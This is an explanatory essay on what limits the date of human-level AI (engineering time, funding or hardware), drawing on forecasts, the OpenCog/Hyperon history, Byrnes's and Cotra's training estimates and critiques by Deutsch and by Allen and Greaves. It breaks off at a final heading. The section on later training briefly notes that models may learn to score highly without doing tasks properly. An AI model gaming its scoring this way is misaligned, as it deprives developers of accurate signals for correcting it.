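# What limits the date of human-level AI: engineering time, funding or hardware

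## Engineering, money and hardware as limits on the date of human-level AI

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Any forecast of when it will arrive depends on a view, stated or not, of what is holding it back. The usual candidates are the time engineers need to turn an idea into a working system, the money to pay for it, and powerful enough computing hardware.

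Current forecasts differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean review of such predictions, Lee (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. For that panel, AGI must outperform a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost.

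Forecasts differ partly because they define human-level AI differently. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that they could do every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about seventy years between two events that are nearly the same. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months and found that most had predicted slower progress, especially those from the most practised forecasters. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast of 2050, but the result is a reason to treat the latest dates with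 some suspicion.

Much of the remaining disagreement about the date comes from disagreement about the main obstacle. Forecasters who think it is chips can estimate the date from the falling price of computing. If the obstacle is design, they have to estimate how many years the work will take, and cheaper chips may not bring the date any closer. If it is a shortage of money, a government could end it in one budget.

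### From the idea to the working system

Engineering time, one possible limit on the date of human-level AI, is the time that detailed design and implementation take once somebody has the general idea. A general idea, such as "a network of simple units that learns from examples", leaves nearly everything open. A detailed design specifies every component and how the components work together. Implementation is writing, testing, training and debugging the system.

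Neural networks took decades to get from the original idea to designs that worked well. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) attributes the decades without progress partly to unsuitable hardware and partly to researchers' mistakes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that shallow networks could not express complex tasks, so two generations of researchers largely avoided neural networks. Much of the progress of the last decade then came from engineering: methods to keep training stable, ad hoc speed-ups and dozens of small changes to the networks' structure. Nobody could have deduced those changes from the original idea. It is unclear how much each cause contributed to the delay, because researchers could hardly have found these techniques on machines too slow to train the networks.

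Engineering time can be measured in person-years, the work one person does in a year, or in serial time, the calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another. Extra people or machines cannot shorten serial time. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, judged that 10,000 people working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 people working for ten. Both teams put in 10,000 person-years, but the larger team has a tenth of the serial time, and extra colleagues cannot make up for this when a researcher needs the result of one experiment to design the next.

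AI systems now do some of the engineering work, so an estimate in years has to specify whether it assumes their help. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts with the time that humans alone would need for the software work, then divides it by the estimated speedup from AI assistance.

### Hardware as a threshold and hardware as a rate

Hardware can delay human-level AI in two ways. It can act as a threshold, if no affordable machine is fast enough to train or run the system, however good the design. For training, the relevant quantity is training compute, the computation used to train a released model. Hardware can also limit the rate of progress, if experiments are slow and researchers have to wait for results. The relevant quantity is then research compute, the computation used for experiments rather than for training or serving released models.

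The threshold view has a long history. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out its usual form: processing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, somebody will probably write the software within two decades after that, and so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. Critics mostly attack the step from cheap hardware to software, because having a fast machine doesn't give anyone the knowledge needed to make it think.

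Even someone who accepts that step can't get a clear date from it. Grace (2015) priced the hardware needed to match a brain under several published estimates of the brain's computation. The results ranged from $3 an hour, using the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate, through $1,000 an hour, using the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, to $1 trillion an hour for a simulation of the brain in biochemical detail. If prices fell tenfold every four years, such hardware would start to cost less than a worker paid $100 an hour at some date between about 2009 and 2055, depending on the estimate. The assumed rate of price decline matters as much as the estimate of the brain's computation. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, elsewhere put the decline at tenfold every ten to sixteen years. At that rate, a fall from $100,000 an hour to $100 would take thirty to forty-eight years instead of twelve.

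The idea of a hardware threshold can at least be tested. Grace pointed out that if hardware passed the brain's level and nothing happened, one could rule out the view that hardware matters overwhelmingly. But it is hard to know when hardware has passed that level. AI Impacts estimated that a machine would compete with a brain at 4 to 130 billion operations per second per dollar of purchase price, and cheap hardware in 2017 delivered 0.3 to 30 billion. Because the two ranges overlap, hardware may already have passed the brain's level by then, but the estimates are too wide to tell.

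If hardware affects the rate of AI progress, there is no threshold to cross, and faster machines help to some degree at every stage. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports an expert survey in which 51.2% of participants thought that unlimited computing would at least double the rate of AI progress. A doubling is large, but it is a modest gain from unlimited hardware. Participants who expected only a doubling were implying that about half of the time is spent on something other than waiting for machines.

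### Money acts through what it buys

Unlike engineering time and hardware, funding affects the date of human-level AI indirectly, by paying for people, machines and data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while an earlier estimate had the total cost of training growing 2.4-fold a year. Part of the difference comes from longer training runs, which occupy the same machine for more months. The rest comes from research staff, who account for a substantial and growing share of development costs.

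The amount of funding a project needs can also fall over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that training a program to sort photographs into categories with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021, because hardware became cheaper and algorithms improved. A project that could not afford this training run in 2017 could therefore have afforded it four years later without raising more money.

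Money also takes time to have an effect. The delay between paying for something, such as a data centre, and being able to use it is called lead time, and it varies greatly between purchases. According to a passage from AI 2027 quoted in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train the next system, while a better chip design needs substantial time before factories produce it at scale.

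### A test for the binding limit

An input is the binding limit if more of it would make the date earlier and more of the others would not. We can find it by considering whether the date would move if we changed one input at a time.

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to imagine that only half as much of one input had been available over the past decade, and to estimate how much progress the field would have lost. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. But the differences were fairly small, and respondents thought that every input had contributed substantially. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected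 some had misread the question. Funding is also difficult to treat as a separate input, since it is hard to imagine half the money supporting the same researchers and the same machines.

To illustrate the test, suppose a project's design work takes six years, hardware adequate to run the finished system is four years away, and the money to build it is two years away. If all three proceed in parallel, the project finishes in six years, when the design work is done. Design is the binding limit, so having the money or adequate hardware today would not change the date. Halving the design work would bring the date forward only from six years to four, because hardware would then be the limit.

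Now suppose that half of the design work consists of waiting for experiments. Three of the six years are thought and writing, and three are waiting. Hardware twice as fast cuts the waiting to a year and a half, and six years become four and a half. What looked like an engineering limit was partly a hardware limit, acting as a rate. In general, if design takes *D* years, a share *w* of it is waiting, and experiments run *s* times as fast, the work takes

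*D* × (1 − *w* + *w*/*s*) years.

With *w* at one half, even infinitely fast experiments leave three years of work.

| Change to the project | Design work | Adequate hardware | Money | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 years |
| Money available today | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 years |
| Adequate machine available today, experiments no faster | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 years |
| Design work halved | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 years |
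| Experiments twice as fast | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 years |
| Experiments ten times as fast | 3.3 | 4 | 2 | 4 years |

The last row assumes that the project gets its speed by running many small experiments on more machines, so a single machine big enough for the finished system is still four years away. The date of human-level AI then depends on when that machine is available rather than on the project's speed.

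The result for money also changes if it can pay for experiments. Suppose the money arrives after two years of design work and immediately doubles the speed of experiments. The remaining four years then shrink to three, and the project finishes after five years. If the money had arrived at the start, the project would have finished after four and a half. The timing of funding therefore moves the date by six months, even though funding failed the test when it could buy only the final machine. If the new equipment had a lead time of one year, the project would finish after five and a quarter years instead of five.

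Running the periods side by side is also an assumption. If the project could not order hardware until it had the money, or begin design until it had the hardware, the periods would add up to twelve years. Saving a year on any of them would then bring the date forward by a year, and no single input would be the limit. Real projects fall somewhere between these arrangements, which is one reason two people can agree on every number and still disagree about which input limits the date.

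### Trading algorithms for hardware

Better algorithms reduce the amount of hardware needed, which the example has so far treated as fixed. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the computation needed for a given result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress in nearly the same way, as a fall in the training compute needed for the same capability, but counts better data as well as better algorithms.

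*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) describes a 2008 comparison of two Go programs that chose their moves by simulating many games, or "playouts", from the current position. MoGo, one of the best programs of its day, was about as strong with 64 playouts as the much weaker FatMan was with 1,024. FatMan therefore needed sixteen times as many playouts, and very roughly sixteen times the computation if a playout takes about the same amount in each program. Each doubling of playouts added around 100 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 100-point lead means winning nearly two games in three. The sixteenfold difference is four doublings, which would come to about 400 points, or ten wins in eleven, though the gains shrank with successive doublings.

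AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) concludes from Go that AGI could come with much more hardware than the brain has, or much less, depending on how good the software is. This makes the hardware threshold for human-level AI less clear. The hardware a system needs also depends on how its computation is divided between training and use. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs for the board game Hex and found that a tenfold increase in training computation could reduce the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. A developer who can't afford to run a system may therefore be able to afford to train a better one that needs less computation to run.

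Some forecasters model the trade-off between better software and more hardware using "effective compute", which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines as software multiplied by physical compute. One operation with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. By this measure, a tenfold better algorithm and ten times as many chips bring the threshold for human-level AI equally close.

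The multiplication describes the exchange once the better algorithm exists. In the search for that algorithm, more researchers may or may not be able to make up for fewer machines. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as computing power. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra machines add nothing. The higher the elasticity, the more easily researchers can make up for missing machines.

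Past gains from algorithms and hardware have been similar in size, which would have no obvious explanation if the two were independent. Grace's 2013 report found that algorithms had contributed between half as much as hardware and just as much on the tasks it covered. Many algorithms may become useful only when machines are fast enough to run them, or researchers may discover them only then. In that case, some of the progress credited to engineers also depended on hardware, and the share of time spent waiting in the invented project would understate the benefit of faster machines.

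## The steps from a design to a working general AI, and how long each takes

During detailed design and implementation, developers design the components, fit them together, try them in small experiments, rewrite the program to run on many processors at once, scale it up and carry out a full training run. They then train the resulting model further, debug it and test it. Most projects repeat some of these steps. Developers may have to rework a single component after a failed experiment, or start over if the program runs too slowly, as happened with OpenCog, a long-running attempt to build AGI.

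### Designing the components

The aim of component design is to turn a theory of what a mind has to do into specifications precise enough to program. A theory can be far from that precise. In the 1990s Ben Goertzel, who now runs the AI organisation SingularityNET, published four books that described the mind as a self-organising system of patterns and included sketches of AI designs. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) that nobody could have programmed those designs without making many further difficult decisions.

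The developers of Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, had to decide how it should store its knowledge. They considered existing databases, but a link in an ordinary graph database joins two items, and their design needed links that could join any number of items and even other links. They could have imitated such links with extra dummy items, but none of the databases supported the kind of search the rest of the design relied on. The team therefore built its own store, Atomspace, and its own programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel had once concluded that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because people who did often found thirty years later that they had spent most of their careers on the language. He made an exception for MeTTa because the team had already built prototypes and knew what it needed.

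Extra designers help only once somebody has settled how the components will exchange information. Before that, two teams may design parts that cannot work together. Faster machines hardly help, because there is little to run yet. The usual failure is a specification that leaves something out, and developers may not notice the gap until they try to join the parts.

### The integration bottleneck

Integration turns separate components into one system. In a 2012 article, Goertzel gave three reasons why nobody had yet built human-level AI: weak computers, little funding and what he called the "integration bottleneck". He argued that a general intelligence needs many components and that the behaviour of the whole depends sensitively on each one. A component that performs well by itself may still be wrong for the system, and a small flaw in it can stop the others from working well.

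Goertzel's theory of intelligence gives a reason to expect this sensitivity. In *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (2011), he proposed that advanced AGI might rest on "cognitive synergy", in which processes that work with different types of memory actively help one another. The idea is modeled on the brain. On this view, when the brain gets stuck on a problem, it translates the problem from one kind of memory to another and tries a different kind of learning. In a machine, a program for logical reasoning might hand a search it cannot finish to a program that learns by trial and error. If the learning program returns poor suggestions, the reasoning fails too, even if the reasoning program has no faults, so developers can't fully test either program until they have both.

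Suppose a system has ten components, each with a 90% chance of being good enough, and works only if all ten are. If the chances are independent, the system works with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% per component, the figure drops to about 11%. After a failed test, the developers still have to find out which component to repair.

More people can repair several components at once, but it then becomes harder to tell which repair caused the next failure. More machines help more, because developers can run several versions of the whole system side by side. Integration is therefore slower for a project with little money and weak hardware, which can run few tests of the whole system. Integration also makes money harder to find. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a 2026 appeal for partners, Goertzel writes that a design with so many parts brings its big payoff only when all of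 them work together, which makes it very hard to pursue for anyone chasing short-term rewards.

Deep learning avoids much of this problem. In a neural network, a single training process adjusts all the parts together to reduce the same error, so developers don't have to match components that different people made for different purposes. Developers still do some integration when they build products that connect a language model to memory stores, programs that run code and programs that check proofs. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel pointed to the accidental release of about 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a sign of how much engineering surrounds the model. But language models were useful before anyone added these parts, so developers can add them one at a time and see whether each one helps, whereas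 most of the value of Goertzel's kind of design is supposed to appear at the end.

### What happened to OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel's own projects are a test of his account. In the late 1990s his company Webmind tried to run large numbers of cooperating programs across the internet, but the computing infrastructure of the time wasn't good enough. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, kept Webmind's philosophy, but its processes acted on a central store of knowledge, which suited ordinary computers better. In 2008 the team published large parts of that code as OpenCog.

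OpenCog had problems with speed and ease of use. Two developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, connected it to a deep learning library so that logical and neural processes could work together. The combination worked but was inefficient, because OpenCog was considerably slower than neural network software, especially on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train neural networks. By about 2020 several developers wanted to rebuild the system almost from scratch, which led to Hyperon.

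In July 2020 Goertzel said it was "fairly likely" that his team could reach human-level AGI in five to seven years if its TrueAGI project, which uses Hyperon, gathered reasonable funding, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*. That meant between mid-2025 and mid-2027. In October 2023 Goertzel and colleagues conceded that Hyperon still lacked many aspects of an ordinary one-year-old's intelligence. They planned an "alpha", an early version for outside developers, for around the end of March 2024. The ASI Alliance, a group that includes SingularityNET, announced Hyperon Alpha 1 at a conference in Lisbon on 13 November 2025, according to *What exactly did SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance announce at Web Summit*, a page on the alliance's community site.

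The developers had planned for five months but took more than twenty-four. The early end of the 2020 range had passed before the alpha existed, and in 2026 Goertzel wrote that his colleagues were still building the full human-level architecture. His other forecasts have also moved. The table includes one he recalled to Shapira, one from an OpenCog roadmap, and one he gave Koetsier around early 2024 in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*.

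| Time of forecast | Forecast for human-level AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | Ten years, "if we really, really try" | About 2017 |
| OpenCog roadmap | Named years | 2019–2021 |
| July 2020 | Five to seven years, with reasonable funding | 2025–2027 |
| About early 2024 | Three to eight years | 2027–2032 |
| 2026 | 12 to 18 months, or "easily" 36 to 48 | 2027–2030 |

Goertzel explains the first miss by saying that companies and governments didn't really try until ChatGPT. He may be right, but this is hard to check. He gave no figure for reasonable funding with his 2020 estimate, so nobody can show that he had the money and failed. A small group has done most of the work on Hyperon, and OpenCog never attracted a large community of volunteers. Goertzel attributes this to software that was hard to use, a lack of simple demonstrations and the unpopularity of AGI at the time. The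 large AI companies' spending doesn't test his design either, because it went to designs that he regarded in 2020 as dead ends.

The late alpha is better evidence, because the developers chose that date themselves and knew what resources they had. Goertzel also told Koetsier that teams working on systems like his were finding it much easier to raise money than before ChatGPT. But the main parts of the alpha were tools for building an intelligence (the program that runs MeTTa and a version of Atomspace that works across many machines), so the work that overran wasn't integration in the sense of the 2012 article. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu described complex AGI designs as "partially implemented and inadequately tested", which still fits Hyperon. Because the project has spent so long on its foundations, we can't tell from its record whether integration would have been the bottleneck.

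### Small experiments and serial time

In a small experiment, developers run a component or a reduced version of the system on a limited problem and measure how well it does, hoping to learn which version is worth enlarging. A result at one size may not hold at another. In the early 1990s Goertzel wrote pattern-recognising programs that led to nothing practical, and he couldn't tell whether the approach was wrong or the programs were too small. A larger machine might have settled the question. He told Shapira that researchers probably need a large number of machines even to run the experiments that would improve the basic learning algorithms.

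Much of a project's serial time comes from experiments that must run in sequence. If a team must run twenty experiments, each taking two weeks and depending on the result of the one before, the sequence takes forty weeks, however many people work on it. With ten times as many machines, the team could try ten variants in each round and might then need fewer rounds. It could also finish each round sooner if it can divide a single experiment among the machines. If neither works, the extra machines don't shorten the forty weeks.

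Researchers can also shorten the sequence by predicting results better. A researcher who correctly predicts the result of an experiment can start on the next one without waiting. A wrong prediction wastes the work that depended on it, so this helps most in areas that researchers already understand well.

### Rewriting and scaling up

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, estimated how long the remaining steps would take once somebody had found the right algorithm. He assumed that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that people could understand but have not yet discovered, and that this algorithm differs fundamentally from today's neural networks. He didn't fully believe these assumptions but adopted them to see what would follow.

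The discoverer would probably start with rough code of the kind a graduate student writes. Engineers would refactor it, reorganising it without changing what it does so that others can understand and extend it. They would also parallelise it, dividing the calculation so that many processors can work on it at once, and either adapt it to existing chips or design new ones. Then they would enlarge the system in stages and fix whatever breaks at each new size. If all goes well, the program can then use a large data centre. A common failure is that the processors spend most of their time waiting for one another's results.

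More engineers help a lot with this work because separate groups can write the software libraries, design the chips and teach new staff at the same time. More machines help little until the program can run on them, and new chips have a lead time.

Byrnes based his time estimate on the history of deep learning, which he said he did not know terribly well. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that drew many researchers into the field, dates from 2012. The first versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main software tools for building neural networks, followed in 2015 and 2016, as did Google's first specialised chip. In 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This development took about seven years. Byrnes lowered his estimate for the new algorithm to three to six years because it could draw on existing GPU servers,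 people who know how to parallelise programs, and companies used to spending millions of dollars on training one model.

The seven years included at least one further discovery as well as engineering, because GPT-2 used the transformer, a network design that researchers published only in 2017. They also included the time companies took to decide that large models were worth paying for. Seven years is therefore probably too long for the engineering of a finished algorithm. But Byrnes assumes in his estimate of three to six years that the first algorithm to work well is the finished one, and the history suggests that it may not be.

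### The full training run

A full training run uses the finished program, the data and the machines to produce a trained model. To estimate its size, Byrnes used figures from a draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, then thirty years of experience, or about 10⁹ seconds, come to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra estimated that this much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. DeepMind used about 10²³ operations over 14 days to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. At the same rate, a run ten times as large would take 140 days, and the system would go through about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time.

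The cost depends heavily on how efficiently a computer can do the brain's work. Cotra's central assumption was that a computer would need about 1,000 times as many operations as the brain, which would raise the cost from $10 million to $10 billion at 2019 prices. Byrnes thought it would need fewer operations than the brain once engineers had spent a few years improving the program. Simulating neurons is wasteful when engineers know what the neurons compute. If thirty neurons only send a wave of activity round in a loop, one line of code for a sine wave can replace them.

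Cotra also doubted that human-level training could be so cheap, because several companies could already have paid for it and none had produced such a system. Byrnes replied that companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Under his assumptions, adequate hardware already exists, and the limit is that nobody knows how to build the system.

The run could take months or decades, depending on how well the algorithm runs in parallel. AI Impacts compared how quickly brains and supercomputers pass messages between their parts, and found that the supercomputers of 2015 were somewhat slower. At that speed, thirty years of experience would take thirty years or more. Buying more chips wouldn't help if the delay came from the connections between them.

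Byrnes, who isn't an expert on parallel computing, thought this too pessimistic. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most of the brain's connections would begin and end within a single chip, where messages travel quickly. He estimated that the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the comparison implied. He also argued that the brain's algorithms must be extremely easy to run in parallel, since the brain can think using neurons about ten million times slower than silicon chips.

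The data can also limit how quickly a system trains. If the system could learn only by operating a robot among people for 20,000 hours, a training run would last more than two years even on infinitely fast computers, unless many robots could pool what they learned. Byrnes considered such a requirement very unlikely, because developers can feed a system videos, books and simulations much faster than real time.

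He expected one or two full runs to be enough, after many smaller studies to choose the settings. He believed that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in one full run. He found it plausible that less than ten years would pass between the discovery of the algorithm and industrial-scale systems for training transformative AI, Cotra's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Less than five of those years would be spent waiting for training runs. By "plausible" he meant a probability above roughly 25%, so a longer period could still be more likely.

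The publicly described training runs were shorter than 140 days, though the companies with the largest systems seldom publish the length of their runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the main training of its V3 language model in 2024 took less than two months on 2,048 GPUs. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 that year and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty equipment. Adding machines shortens a run only if developers can keep them all busy, and it also leads to more breakdowns. Developers may also choose to train for longer as they get more machines.

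### Later training, debugging and testing

After the full run, a language model can continue a text well but may not follow instructions or solve hard problems reliably. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or on problems whose answers a computer can check. This used to take very little computation. For V3, DeepSeek reported about 5,000 GPU-hours of later training out of nearly 2.8 million in total. For V3.2, a year later, the company used more than a tenth as much computation for later training as for the main run.

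More machines let the model practise on more problems at once, and more people can write examples and rate answers in parallel. But each round of practice starts from the model the last round produced, so the rounds have to run one after another. The scoring often fails. The model may learn to get high scores without doing the task properly, and the developers then have to change the scoring and repeat the training.

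In debugging and testing, developers look for faults in the trained model and the software around it, and decide whether to release the system. Testers can run thousands of short tests at once, but testing the system on a task that takes it a week still takes a week, however many machines they have. If they find a fault that comes from the main training, they may have to choose between working around it and repeating that training.

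This work can take longer than the training run itself. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. In 2026 Google delayed the release of Gemini 3.5 Pro by months to improve its coding, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in the newsletter This Week in NLP.

### From a method to a product

The public dates of well-known systems show how long the steps have taken together.

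| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | About 7 years |
| Transformer paper, June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 2 years 11 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2 years 6 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 11 months |
| Start of Hyperon, about 2020 | Hyperon Alpha 1, November 2025 | About 5 years |

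When Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, they had already designed, assembled and tested it. Their larger model had taken three and a half days to train on eight GPUs. Most of the three years between the transformer and GPT-3 therefore went on scaling up. OpenAI first built two smaller models, and the second, GPT-2, had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Some of this work was engineering, but OpenAI also had to find money and computers. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and supplied the computers that trained GPT-3, which appeared ten months later. The smaller models had given investors a reason to expect that a larger one would be better, so the funding also depended on the engineering.

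Hardware explains less of the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI had to collect examples and ratings from people and work out how to train a model on them. It published its method in early 2022, at about the same time as it finished the main training of the model behind ChatGPT. It spent the rest of that year on further training, testing and deciding to offer the public a chatbot. The public dates don't show how long each of these took, but a bigger data centre would probably not have saved much time.

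The first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, led to successors much faster. OpenAI demonstrated o3 three months after it released o1-preview, but took another four months to release o3 to the public. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which it made by training V3 further. In 2026 Goertzel mentioned GPT-5.5 to Shapira as an ordinary example of a current model. These developers already had trained language models, data centres and paying customers, so they could begin at the later-training step. The intervals also leave out the research that came before o1-preview, because they are measured from a product release, while the transformer's interval is measured from a research paper.

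This history supports Byrnes's view that a new method can inherit much of the existing infrastructure, provided that it fits. Reasoning models fitted almost perfectly, but Hyperon fitted badly. Goertzel told Koetsier that developers had refined the whole stack of hardware and software much more for deep neural networks than for other kinds of algorithm. Hyperon's first five years already fall within Byrnes's range of three to six, and the project has not yet scaled up a complete system. However, Byrnes was describing an algorithm already known to work, which would attract far more engineers and money than Hyperon has had.

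## Estimates of how much work remains

To estimate the engineering time before human-level AI, a forecaster has to decide what today's systems lack. The history of recent models is a guide if they need only more scale and refinement, but there is no comparable history to extend if they need a theory of how minds work. Published views therefore vary widely. One writer thinks a single idea could be enough, others expected human-level AI to arrive only after this century, and two figures for roughly the same stretch of development differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

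### One missing idea

In *Creative Blocks* (2012), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch argued that human-level AI is certainly possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process, including those in the brain. He also thought that research on human-level AI had made no progress in six decades, and he wanted to explain why.

Deutsch's explanation was that programmers did not know what they were trying to program. Someone who writes a program to convert temperatures can list the correct outputs in advance and test for them. Deutsch took the defining ability of a general intelligence to be creativity, meaning the ability to produce new explanations. Nobody can list the acceptable explanations of dark matter in advance, because whoever wrote the list would already have done the creative work. He also did not think that a machine could get explanations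 by extrapolating from experience. He had seen thousands of calendars with years that began with "19", but the change to "20" didn't surprise him because he understood how calendars work. He concluded that researchers need a philosophical account of how minds create explanations before they can write the program.

Deutsch based his claim that one idea might be enough on biology. He believed that humans have this ability and other apes don't, so the information behind it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But if intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees already have three, those differences cover only the fourth. An engineer would have to build all four, and in 2012 nobody knew how to build even a chimpanzee's mind. The programs engineers already had for perception, memory and planning would reduce that work only if they were adequate substitutes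 for what an ape's brain does.

Critics also pointed out that a program can generate hypotheses, work out their consequences and compare them with existing data, all without a list of right answers. But there are too many possible hypotheses to search without a way to focus on the promising ones, and Deutsch's missing idea may be how to do this.

Language models have weakened Deutsch's argument. They learn by predicting text, which is close to the method he ruled out, yet they write working programs and contribute to original mathematics. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that nobody specified in advance, and a trained model proposes sensible steps far more often than a random search would. But people still choose most of the problems, and Deutsch thinks this matters a great deal. In a talk summarised by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, he denied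 that progress in AI is progress in AGI. He later responded to a test proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which a future GPT-8 makes a great discovery in physics. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he answered that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software.

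That answer makes his view hard to use in a forecast. If nothing a model does counts as progress, an observer can't tell whether the idea is one year away or a hundred. His view also doesn't include an estimate of the person-years needed. Until somebody has the idea, money and chips help only by letting more people look for it. Developers would then still have to design, build and train the system.

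### Understanding the brain first

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, expected a long wait for human-level AI because they thought the science was hard. Allen was a co-founder of Microsoft, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for him. They were answering Kurzweil, who had predicted that by 2045 machines would bring about a "singularity", a point at which they surpass all human abilities and the future becomes impossible to predict.

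Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough without far better software, and that writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance is harder than the last.

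Allen and Greaves considered two ways round the problem. One was to copy a brain without understanding it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. The other was to build an equivalent of the brain from scratch, but they thought the complexity brake applied to AI research too. The AI programs of the time were brittle. The best medical diagnosis programs contained immense detail about the human body but could not deduce that a tightrope walker must have good balance. Allen and Greaves thought that, barring rare and unexpected insights, people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

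AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* objects that Allen's essay gives no rates of progress. Knowing that progress is slow and that much work remains is not enough to rule out a particular date. Suppose that understanding cognition takes ten steps, the first of which lasts two years. If each step takes 10% longer than the one before, the ten steps take about 32 years. Counting from 2011, that gives 2043, two years before Kurzweil's date of 2045. If each step takes 50% longer, the ten steps take about 227 years. Both cases have a "complexity brake", in that each step takes longer than the last, and the essay gives no basis for choosing between them.

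In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered Allen mainly by arguing that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain looks. The design has to come from the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression. Roughly half of that concerns the brain, which makes the brain's design smaller than many commercial programs. That is too little information to specify each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections, so most of them must come from repeated patterns and from learning. Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that a computer could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

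We can't tell from the size of a design how long it will take to work out. A commenter on a later essay by Byrnes gave an even lower estimate for the brain's genetic code, about one megabyte, but added that researchers might still need a long time to reverse engineer it. The planning problem is also a favourable example, because its goal was precise and researchers could measure every improvement. Nobody had a comparable measure of progress towards understanding thought.

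In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), Lincoln Cannon argued that understanding doesn't have to come first, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves's bird example is an answer to the argument about scanning, but language models have since supported Cannon's general point. Developers train these models on text without any deep theory of cognition and only partly understand how the finished models work, yet the models easily make the inference about the tightrope walker.

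Allen and Greaves could call this one of the rare insights they had allowed for, but an exception that broad leaves much less of their forecast to test. Their argument could still hold for whatever language models lack. The complexity brake hardly matters if more training can fix the remaining faults, but it could still cause a long delay if researchers need a theory of how people learn and reason to fix them.

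### Difficulty that rises with intelligence

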